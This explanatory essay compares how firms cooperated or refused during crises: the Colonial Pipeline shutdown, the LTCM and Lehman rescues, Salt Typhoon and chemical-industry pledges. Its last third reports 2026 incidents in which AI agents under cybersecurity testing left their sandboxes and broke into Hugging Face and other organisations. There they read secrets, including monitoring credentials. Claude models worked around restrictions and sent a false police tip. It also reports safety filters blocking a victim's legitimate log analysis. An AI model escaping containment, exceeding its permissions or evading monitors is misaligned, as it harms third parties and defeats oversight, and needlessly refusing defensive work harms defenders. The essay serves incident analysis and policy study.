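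Colonial could stop quickly because one company ran the whole pipeline and one supervisor could order it closed. The company had five major investors, including Koch Industries and a division of Shell, but the supervisor did not have to ask any of them. Colonial had also trained employees for years to stop first when they saw a hazard. Blount gave the example of an extension cord that someone might trip over.

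Colonial's own property was also at risk. If the malware had reached the controls, it could have damaged the pipeline or caused a spill, and the company would have faced repairs and lawsuits. A shutdown was expensive, but Colonial could reverse it. The supervisor would have had a much harder decision if the intruders had left the pipeline alone and used Colonial's computers to attack a hospital.

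Nobody in the control room represented the drivers, airports and ambulance services that needed the fuel. Senator Maggie Hassan asked Blount whether Colonial's cost-benefit analyses had ever included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy. "I would not say that we approached it that way," he answered. He argued that keeping the pipeline safe served the public anyway, and said his main worry on the first day was fuel for first responders. Even so, the company decided when to stop and restart based on its own view of the risk, while the public bore most of the shortage.

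Better preparation might have shortened the shutdown. Blount acknowledged that many of the people who knew how to run the pipeline by hand had retired or were about to. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, proposed fining Colonial $986,400 for control room failings. The largest part, $846,300, was for not preparing adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, according to MeriTalk. The regulator also wanted Colonial to test its plans for manual operation in every control room. The proposed fine was less than a quarter of the ransom, so it gave a company of Colonial's size little financial reason to prepare.

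### The reviews Colonial postponed

Before the attack, TSA had asked Colonial at least 13 times to take part in voluntary reviews of its physical security and cybersecurity. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, who chaired one of the House subcommittees investigating the attack, said Colonial repeatedly delayed, citing the pandemic, and sometimes did not answer the agency's emails. Colonial agreed to the cybersecurity review three weeks after the attack, but in mid-June it still had not agreed to the physical one.

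Blount denied that Colonial had refused the cybersecurity review. He told the Senate committee that the pandemic had interfered at first and that the company was then preparing to move to a new headquarters. It had since scheduled the review for the end of July. Colonial eventually agreed to a virtual review, which weakens the pandemic excuse, although TSA may not have offered one from the start. Other operators also found time for reviews, and CISA told the House committee that it and TSA expected to complete 52 of them at pipeline companies by the end of the fiscal year.

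A review might not have prevented the attack. Blount described it as a questionnaire that probably would not have found the old account. TSA described a more thorough review that included analyzing traffic on important parts of the network and studying how the company had connected its systems. But Colonial's own penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a network, had missed the account. A review might have been more useful for showing whether the company could keep the pipeline running safely after losing its office computers.

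TSA had not put much effort into pipelines either. More than 3,000 companies operate pipelines in the United States, but TSA had only six pipeline security positions until late 2019, when it began expanding the staff to 34.

### From advice to orders

TSA used its existing authority to issue its first mandatory cybersecurity directive for pipelines on May 27, 2021, less than three weeks after the shutdown. The directive required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA and name a cybersecurity coordinator. They also had to compare their defenses with TSA's existing guidelines and tell the agency how they would fix any gaps.

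Blount said that Colonial's response on May 7 had matched the new requirements almost exactly. This claim was easier to make because the first directive mostly covered reporting and self-assessment. Senator Rob Portman pointed out that it did not require companies to adopt specific protections, such as a second check at login.

A second directive, in July 2021, required specific protections and a plan for recovering from an attack. Operators complained that some of the requirements were too rigid for pipeline equipment. In 2022, TSA revised the directive to set results that companies had to achieve and give them more choice in how to achieve them. One of these addressed the weakness that Colonial had exposed by requiring operators to separate their networks, so that the pipeline could keep running safely if an attacker got into the office computers.

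The directives were temporary, and TSA had to keep renewing them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent regulation that would require higher-risk pipeline and rail operators to maintain cybersecurity programs and report incidents. The proposal would leave the decision to stop a pipeline during an attack mainly to the company that runs it.

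## When have firms cooperated, or refused, at their own cost?

Colonial stopped its pipeline to protect its own equipment as well as the public. Firms that acted when doing nothing would have cost them less are harder to find. The closest well-documented cases come from banking, telecommunications and the chemical industry.

### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

In September 1998, fourteen banks and securities firms put about $3.6 billion into a failing hedge fund after the New York Fed, the branch of the US central bank that deals with Wall Street, called them together. The fund, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), bet that small price gaps between similar securities would close. By the end of 1997, it owed about $30 for every dollar of its own money, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. In August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and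 stopped paying its debts. Investors rushed into the safest securities, the gaps widened, and LTCM lost 44 percent of its value in a month.

More than 75 firms had trades with LTCM. If it had defaulted, they would all have tried to sell at once, and prices would have fallen for everyone else too. McDonough (1998), then president of the New York Fed, told Congress that those firms might have lost several billion dollars. He had worried more that some credit markets would stop working for a day or longer, which would have made it harder for ordinary businesses to borrow.

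The Fed had no legal authority over hedge funds, so it could only bring the creditors together. Early on September 22, one of McDonough's colleagues met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the firms that knew most about LTCM's position. UBS joined them later. They sent teams to see whether anyone could take over the fund's holdings, but the teams decided this was not feasible. That left a joint investment as the last resort. Thirteen firms discussed it that evening but could not agree how much each should pay.

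The next morning, a group led by Warren Buffett offered to buy the LTCM fund, and the talks stopped until the offer lapsed at 12:30 p.m. By about 6 p.m., fourteen firms had agreed to pay. Eleven put in $300 million each and three put in less. The French bank Crédit Agricole declined, as did Bear Stearns, which argued that processing LTCM's trades already exposed it to enough risk.

Most of the firms paid because a collapse would have hurt them too. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) notes that all 13 firms the Fed called in had money in the fund, as investors or creditors. But the rescue had a free-rider problem, much like sharing warnings does. Suppose a collapse would cost a bank $500 million and its share of the rescue is $300 million. The bank should pay if the rescue would fail without it. If the others will go ahead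 anyway, it can keep its $300 million and still avoid the collapse, which is roughly what Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole did.

Meeting in one building made it harder to refuse, because the Fed and every competitor could see who did. McDonough testified that "no Federal Reserve official pressured anyone", though he had an obvious reason to say so to a committee examining the Fed's role. But officials hardly needed to threaten firms that would have to deal with the New York Fed for years. There is little sign that the Fed later punished Bear Stearns. According to New York Fed testimony, a Fed loan in March 2008 kept Bear Stearns out of bankruptcy while JPMorgan Chase arranged to buy it.

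In return for their money, the firms received 90 percent of the fund and supervised its managers, and they had their investment back by the end of 1999. The rescue is therefore good evidence that competitors can agree within two days to share a large cost when they all expect to lose by doing nothing. It is much weaker evidence that a firm would pay mainly to protect strangers.

### The Lehman weekend

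Ten years later, officials tried the same approach with the investment bank Lehman Brothers. On Friday, September 12, 2008, the heads of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and other firms gathered at the New York Fed (Fortune, *Three days that shook the world*, 2008). At 6:15 p.m., Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told them there would be no bailout and that only a private solution could save Lehman (CNNMoney, 2008).

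The bankers had some reason to doubt him. According to the Richmond Fed, many people had taken the Fed's role in 1998 as confirmation that some firms were too big or too connected to be allowed to fail. The government had also helped save Bear Stearns six months before the Lehman meeting. A bank that expected the government to provide money eventually would have had good reason to hold back its own.

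Even so, the banks were willing to contribute. By Sunday morning they had terms for financing that would let the British bank Barclays buy Lehman. But Barclays needed approval from Britain's financial regulator, and at about 9:45 a.m. Paulson told Lehman's president that the regulator had rejected the deal, CNNMoney reported. Bank of America, the other potential buyer, bought Merrill Lynch instead. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

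By convening the firms, officials therefore got the voluntary payments they wanted, but they could not get a buyer for Lehman. The British regulator did not answer to American officials and had its own country's banks to protect. Lehman's losses may also have been too large for any private group to cover. The heads of the New York Fed, the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed that it was "just way too big a hole", according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which conducted the official investigation of the crisis.

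### What telephone companies shared about Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into at least nine American telephone and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Much of the harm fell on the companies' customers, whereas bankers in 1998 and 2008 could see what a collapse would do to their own firms. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, who was then running for president. At several carriers, the hackers also got into the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

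Companies and officials shared information, but not smoothly. CISA first noticed Salt Typhoon on federal networks, then used tips from industry to help trace it to the carriers. A CISA official told CyberScoop that none of the victims had detected the activity themselves. Some of the largest carriers first heard of the group from a *Wall Street Journal* article in September 2024, according to CyberScoop's *'Whatever we did was not enough'*. Officials were soon notifying victims every day. One industry source complained that calls from several agencies took time from staff who were trying to remove the intruders. The CISA official accepted that some of the criticism was fair, but said the government sometimes gave companies new information every hour.

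After months of searching for hackers, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The company says the hackers entered through another provider's connection and did not reach customers' calls or messages. It shared their technique with federal agencies and other carriers. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) points out that T-Mobile has not published enough technical detail for outsiders to check its account.

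Cutting the cable cost T-Mobile little and protected the rest of its network. Explaining the attack to competitors brought less direct benefit, although T-Mobile had just learned that a weakness in another company's network could threaten its own.

By contrast, outside lawyers may have told incident responders at two major carriers not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon. Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026) attributes this claim to a person familiar with the matter, who did not name the carriers. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but the possible motive is clear. Publicly traded companies must disclose serious cyber incidents to investors, and they cannot disclose an intrusion they have not found.

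### The assessments that AT&T and Verizon withheld

In December 2024, AT&T and Verizon said their networks were secure. Weeks earlier, US officials had said it was impossible to predict when the hackers would be fully removed. In June 2025, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to both chief executives to ask for documents to support their claims.

The companies said they had hired Mandiant, the security firm that had also worked for Colonial, to assess the intrusion and verify how far they had contained it. They confirmed that Mandiant had written assessments but refused to hand them over. In July, Cantwell asked Mandiant for every report on the attacks it had written for the two carriers, a list of recommendations the carriers had not fully carried out, and records of what the work had cost. Her letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025),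 set a deadline of August 6.

Mandiant did not provide the documents either, apparently because AT&T and Verizon told it not to, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. Colonial, by contrast, had told Mandiant to answer the FBI's and CISA's questions, but those agencies were helping Colonial during an emergency, while Cantwell was checking the carriers' public claims months later.

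In February 2026, Cantwell asked the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, to call both chief executives to testify. AT&T and Mandiant declined to comment to Nextgov/FCW. Cantwell wrote that the carriers had given no "compelling reason" for withholding the reports, so they may have given a reason she did not accept. They could plausibly worry that a leaked list of weaknesses could help another attacker, or that customers suing a carrier could use it as evidence. Letting senators read the reports in private would reduce the risk of a leak, but the companies might still fear the lawsuits.

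As a member of the minority, Cantwell could not call the hearing herself. Congress had been slow to question the companies even before her request. As of May 2025, no telecommunications executive had appeared before a committee to explain the breach, according to *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon* (Leiserson, 2025). After the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders reached many companies and agencies through a software update, executives testified within two months.

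### A rule that lasted ten months

Some officials concluded from Salt Typhoon that voluntary measures were not enough. Tucker (2024) reported that Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House cyber adviser, called voluntary practices "inadequate" against Chinese, Russian and Iranian hacking of infrastructure. British officials had told her that their country's rules would have helped them find and contain the hackers faster. Another former US official doubted that regulation would have made the difference, since closely regulated companies get hacked too.

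On January 16, 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks. The next month, three industry groups asked it to reconsider. During the year, carriers agreed to fix outdated equipment faster, tighten access to their systems, search harder for intruders, and share more information. In November the commission withdrew the ruling. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) said that the earlier commissioners had misread the law and that working with the carriers had achieved more than the ruling would have.

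The timing makes that last claim hard to judge. The carriers offered improvements while a binding rule was in force and they were asking the FCC to drop it. They may have planned the work anyway or offered it to get rid of the rule. It is also unclear how much they have done. The FCC described a significant change in the carriers' security practices, while Cantwell cited reports that they had taken few protective steps because of the cost.

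The government had also withheld bad news. In 2022, a report commissioned by CISA warned that American telephone networks had "major structural vulnerabilities", but CISA kept it from the public for four years, until a lawsuit made it public. Senator Ron Wyden argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require better security before the Salt Typhoon hacks. His claim is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not broken in through SS7, an old signaling system that was one of the report's main concerns.

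### A review board without subpoenas

An independent investigation might have settled some of these disputes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated the Log4j flaw, took up Salt Typhoon in late 2024. Barnabi explains in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that the government modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board. Unlike the transportation board, which can subpoena an airline's records after a crash, the cyber board had to rely on companies to cooperate. The Biden administration asked Congress to give it subpoena power, according to the encyclopedia article *Cyber Safety Review Board*.

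Companies sometimes cooperated even when the result embarrassed them. Microsoft took part in the board's review of a 2023 Chinese intrusion into its email service, and the board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the federal government, so refusing would also have been risky.

The board never learned whether the telephone companies would be as open. President Trump dismissed all 15 members in January 2025, on his first full day back in office, Krebs on Security (2025) reported. One of them said the Salt Typhoon review was still in its early stages. A former member expected that any successors would have to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

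The government escaped scrutiny along with the carriers. Jamil Jaffer, one of the dismissed members, told CyberScoop that he would have pressed the board to examine what the government had known about the hackers and when.

### Promises in the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers better evidence about whether companies usually keep costly promises than a few famous cases do. US law requires many plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers can compare what companies promised with what they released.

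In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later started Responsible Care, a program whose members promise to follow codes on pollution and safety. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the program to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. According to Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, trade associations have generally adopted them in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. So the members' promises came partly from outside pressure.

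King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared chemical plants owned by members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, with plants owned by other companies. They used federal emissions reports, weighted the emissions by toxicity, and adjusted for plant size. The members' plants improved more slowly. At the time, the program had no outside inspections and did not expel companies that broke their promises. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties.

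Companies chose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. If the dirtiest companies joined to improve their reputations, their later record might reflect the kind of companies they were rather than the effect of the program. Economists tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the program.

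Lenox describes several ways a voluntary program can go wrong. A company with a poor record may join because membership makes it look better, which economists call adverse selection. Once inside, it may do less than it promised if nobody checks, which is moral hazard. Companies can also free-ride on the industry's better reputation.

Lenox told Duke's student newspaper, the *Duke Chronicle*, that the industry had nonetheless been cleaning up over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the same article, an industry representative replied that the association had since replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification.

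King later found that the more effective programs rely on pressure from advocacy groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and often bring in outsiders to check compliance, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. These programs are still voluntary because companies can stay out, but a member that breaks its promises is likely to be caught and may face a binding rule.

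This research applies more directly to long-term security work than to a decision a company must make overnight. A bill that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced in September 2026 would create voluntary security practices and an optional certification for telephone companies, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Certification would give carriers with good security an easy way to prove it, but those with serious weaknesses could decline to take part, much as Colonial postponed its reviews. AI companies' promises have the same problem if nobody outside the companies can check them.

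### What made refusal difficult

The firms that rescued LTCM had their own money at risk and knew the maximum they could lose by helping. Their teams had examined the fund's positions, so they didn't have to rely on its managers' account of the danger. Any firm that refused would also have to deal with the other firms and the Fed afterward. Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole refused anyway, but the rescue went ahead because it didn't need every firm's consent and the other fourteen could cover the cost.

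For AT&T and Verizon, by contrast, the people most at risk from a remaining weakness were their customers and the officials China wanted to spy on. Releasing the assessments might have led to lawsuits or new rules, at a cost nobody could estimate, while refusing brought critical letters and some bad publicity. Because Cantwell could not read the assessments, she could not show that withholding them had endangered anyone.

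None of these cases is a clear example of a firm knowingly accepting a large, avoidable loss just to protect others. Such cases may still exist, since a company that disconnects an important system at an official's request may never mention it, and one that refuses has even less reason to. The public learned about LTCM because so much of Wall Street was involved, about the missing assessments because a senator published her letters, and about the cut cable two years later, when the story made T-Mobile look good. Because so many other decisions are not public, nobody can calculate from these cases how often firms cooperate.

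## How fast did AI companies stop and report their own incidents in 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies later published detailed timelines showing how long each took to notice the problem, stop it and tell others. Officials do not appear to have ordered either company to do any of this, although it is unclear whether the AI laws of California, New York or the European Union required OpenAI to report the incident. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents in their own testing.

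### The warning in June

OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks with little human supervision.

On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders traced the scanning to an evaluation in which agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary. OpenAI did not give their reasons.

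Another OpenAI team had noticed the messages in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. The leaders of incident response apparently did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the software service and it failed. Responders then found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a new copy. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet again.

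OpenAI would have lost little by stopping one evaluation on June 27, because no customer depended on it and staff could have restarted it later. The decision not to stop it therefore looks more like a misjudgment than an attempt to protect revenue. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI started new ones in July, but reading the messages more closely could have shown staff what the agents could do.

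OpenAI later accepted that it had reacted too slowly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day, the company wrote only that they "could have".

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 12:38 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action there was at 10:14 a.m. on Monday, about 58 hours later. Hugging Face's security team had cut off their network access by then, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

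The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including preparations on other companies' systems. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests they were taking.

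It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday. Hugging Face wrote the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Several of its security tools produced warnings during the attack, but the system gave them too low a priority, so nobody connected them in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

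Once it understood the problem, Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside investigators, without waiting for anyone else. It also reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on July 16, three days after the last recorded action. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and said the company did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

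Hugging Face risked some embarrassment by publishing so early, but most of these steps protected its own business. Its engineers were defending their employer's network, as were the T-Mobile staff who cut the cable to a compromised system.

### The AI services that would not analyze the attack

Hugging Face first sent its logs of the intruder's actions to leading commercial AI models for help analyzing them. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

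Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's network.

The filters worked automatically, so nobody at Anthropic appears to have decided to turn Hugging Face away. Hugging Face still lost the use of some of the best available tools while responding to an AI incident, and it is unclear how much this slowed its work. The company said it was not arguing against safety filters, and it urged other defenders to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed one. A small hospital or water utility would find that advice harder to follow, because it may have neither the computers nor the staff.

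AI companies can also approve defenders in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted cybersecurity users after the incident, which gave Hugging Face's security team more freedom to use OpenAI's models. An emergency plan would need to provide this access before an attack, or at least name someone who could grant it over a weekend.

### How OpenAI discovered its own part

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The evaluations were still running, and apparently neither side knew that OpenAI's own models were responsible.

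At 8:03 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised another alert about unusual activity inside the company's research systems. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 1:37 p.m., about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool, so the delay put OpenAI's own network at risk as well as other people's.

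The alert did not mention Hugging Face. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while responding to an attack against it. OpenAI realized during this exchange that the two incidents were the same, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

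| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early alert to the intrusion at Hugging Face | June 27 to July 11 | 14 days |
| Start of the intrusion to the agents' last recorded action there | July 11 to July 13 | About 58 hours |
| Last recorded action to Hugging Face's public notice | July 13 to July 16 | 3 days |
| Start of the intrusion to the alert that led OpenAI to investigate | July 11 to July 19 | 8 days |
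| That alert to OpenAI's first move to stop the evaluations | July 19 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Start of the intrusion to Hugging Face learning the source | July 11 to July 20 | 9 days |
| Hugging Face learning the source to OpenAI's public statement | July 20 to July 21 | 1 day |
| OpenAI's public statement to its full technical report | July 21 to August 26 | 36 days |

The eight days before the July 19 alert matter most. Hugging Face blocked the intruding agents on July 13 but could not stop them at their source because it did not know where they came from. They remained active inside OpenAI for six more days and could have entered another company's network.

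OpenAI has since told its responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it had learned from the incident.

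### Did the companies cooperate well?

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating the attack and repairing the damage. The companies announced the cause within about a day of connecting their investigations. OpenAI then contributed to Hugging Face's public timeline. It also told JFrog, the developer of the shared software, about the flaws its models had found, so that other users could get a fix.

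The case against is that Hugging Face, the victim, spent more than a week without knowing who had attacked it. It had to treat the intruder as a possible criminal and guess at its motives, while OpenAI, the only company that could have explained the attack, had not noticed its own part in it. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) quoted the researcher Marley Smith, who asked whether OpenAI had left the agent unattended or had known about it and been unable to contain it. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

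Both views can be right, because they concern different stages. OpenAI was slow to discover the incident but reported it quickly once it had. Its willingness to report is harder to judge, because Hugging Face's investigation had turned up one of OpenAI's internal server names and might have identified OpenAI anyway. If OpenAI had stayed silent and Hugging Face had then exposed it, the damage to OpenAI's reputation would have been much worse. Delangue's praise also deserves some caution, because OpenAI published it in its own announcement and is a customer of his company.

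The two companies were in contact on July 17. If Hugging Face had already found the server name and mentioned it then, OpenAI could have made the connection and stopped the evaluations two days sooner. It is unclear whether Hugging Face's investigators had found the name by that date. The sector centers and the JCDC are meant for exchanging such details quickly, but neither appears to have been involved.

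Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings and asked two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behavior. The two groups found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. That period excludes the decision not to stop the evaluation in June and the days after the attack when OpenAI did not know about it.

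### Who else the agents reached

OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, named Hugging Face as the only outside victim. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that an executive at Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, had confirmed that OpenAI's agents also broke into one of its customers' systems. Modal's own platform remained secure. The agents had entered the customer's system on July 9, 19 days before the public learned of it.

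On the same day, OpenAI (2026) updated its statement to say that the models had used four accounts on four services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. The models had used two of the four accounts to store data or relay traffic and had only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the services' owners. The August report added detail about one of these services but called it only "Organization 1", so the service's other users could not tell from the report that agents had misused an account there.

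It is unclear when OpenAI told each of these parties. Some delay is understandable, because investigators had to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done. OpenAI also published its early findings before it had a complete list, which gave defenders useful information sooner. But in an emergency where the agents were still active, a victim that learned of the danger 19 days later could already have suffered most of the harm.

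### What the government did

Government agencies do not appear to have detected, stopped or traced the intrusion. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by July 16, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company called the FBI before hearing from OpenAI about the attack. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. The two companies connected the incidents by comparing credentials, though the FBI may have done useful work privately.

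State officials acted later and used legal powers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, about five weeks after the company's announcement. Other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents. Members of Congress introduced a bill in response. The White House task force that now wants early warning of such incidents did not exist until October.

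Federal agencies did much more after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The attack on Hugging Face caused no shortage and ended quickly, so officials had less to do. The FBI also already knew of the criminals who attacked Colonial, whereas in July nobody in government seems to have known that the attack on Hugging Face came from a test at an American company. No agency had the job of asking AI developers whether one of their models was loose.

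Security experts disagreed about the legal response. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and led to its creator's conviction. In October, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that policymakers wanted AI companies to face consequences for such attacks, but that existing law might not offer a clear way to impose them.

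The uncertainty affects what companies will voluntarily report. If prosecutors charge a company soon after it admits that its model broke into someone's network, the next company's lawyers may advise it to say less. But companies have less reason to spend money on preventing a loss of control over their models if they face no consequences for it. A law could reduce this conflict by punishing late reporting more severely than the incident itself.

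### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's response became expensive after it found the cause. It blocked the evaluation on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. Staff found and shut down one more version on July 29. The company also paused a major stage of training for its newest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI described the cost and the delays to its research as significant but did not give a figure.

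No law or order appears to have required the pause, which makes it one of the better examples of an AI company accepting a loss for safety, though OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to pause. The agents had gained administrator control of part of its research systems, so continuing without repairs would have been reckless even for a purely self-interested company. Axios reported in July that OpenAI was also seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, and Reuters noted that it was preparing for a possible public share sale. A second incident could have harmed both plans.

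The pause also did not affect the products that customers were paying for. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved, but in a test version with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI kept selling the public version. That decision was reasonable, since OpenAI found that its normal product setup made such behavior far less likely, but it also meant that OpenAI never had to choose between stopping a danger and keeping its customers.

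### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted at least one competitor, Anthropic, to check its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days later, on July 23, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). It checked more than 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on July 30 that three of its Claude models had accessed the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left them connected to the internet.

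The review took a week, but *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reported that the incidents dated back to April, so at least one had gone unnoticed for 12 weeks or more. One model had reached a production database, and another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm.

Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). This is more worrying than the Hugging Face incident, in which the company caught the intruder itself. When a victim has weaker security, the developer's own staff may be the only people able to discover the incident, and they have to look for it. Anthropic probably would not have looked when it did if OpenAI had kept quiet.

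Anthropic also suspended all cybersecurity evaluations that could reach the public internet. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth intrusion. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. British government testers had reported a separate incident, so officials sometimes helped find these problems.

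Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. In all, four leading developers confirmed such incidents within about two months. This suggests that the cause was a weakness in how the industry tested its models, which no single company could have fixed for everyone.

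### The false police tip

Anthropic published its next disclosure on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal.

In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, so it apparently did not mislead detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covered the police department's complaint that Anthropic took an "unacceptable" two months to detect and report the incident.

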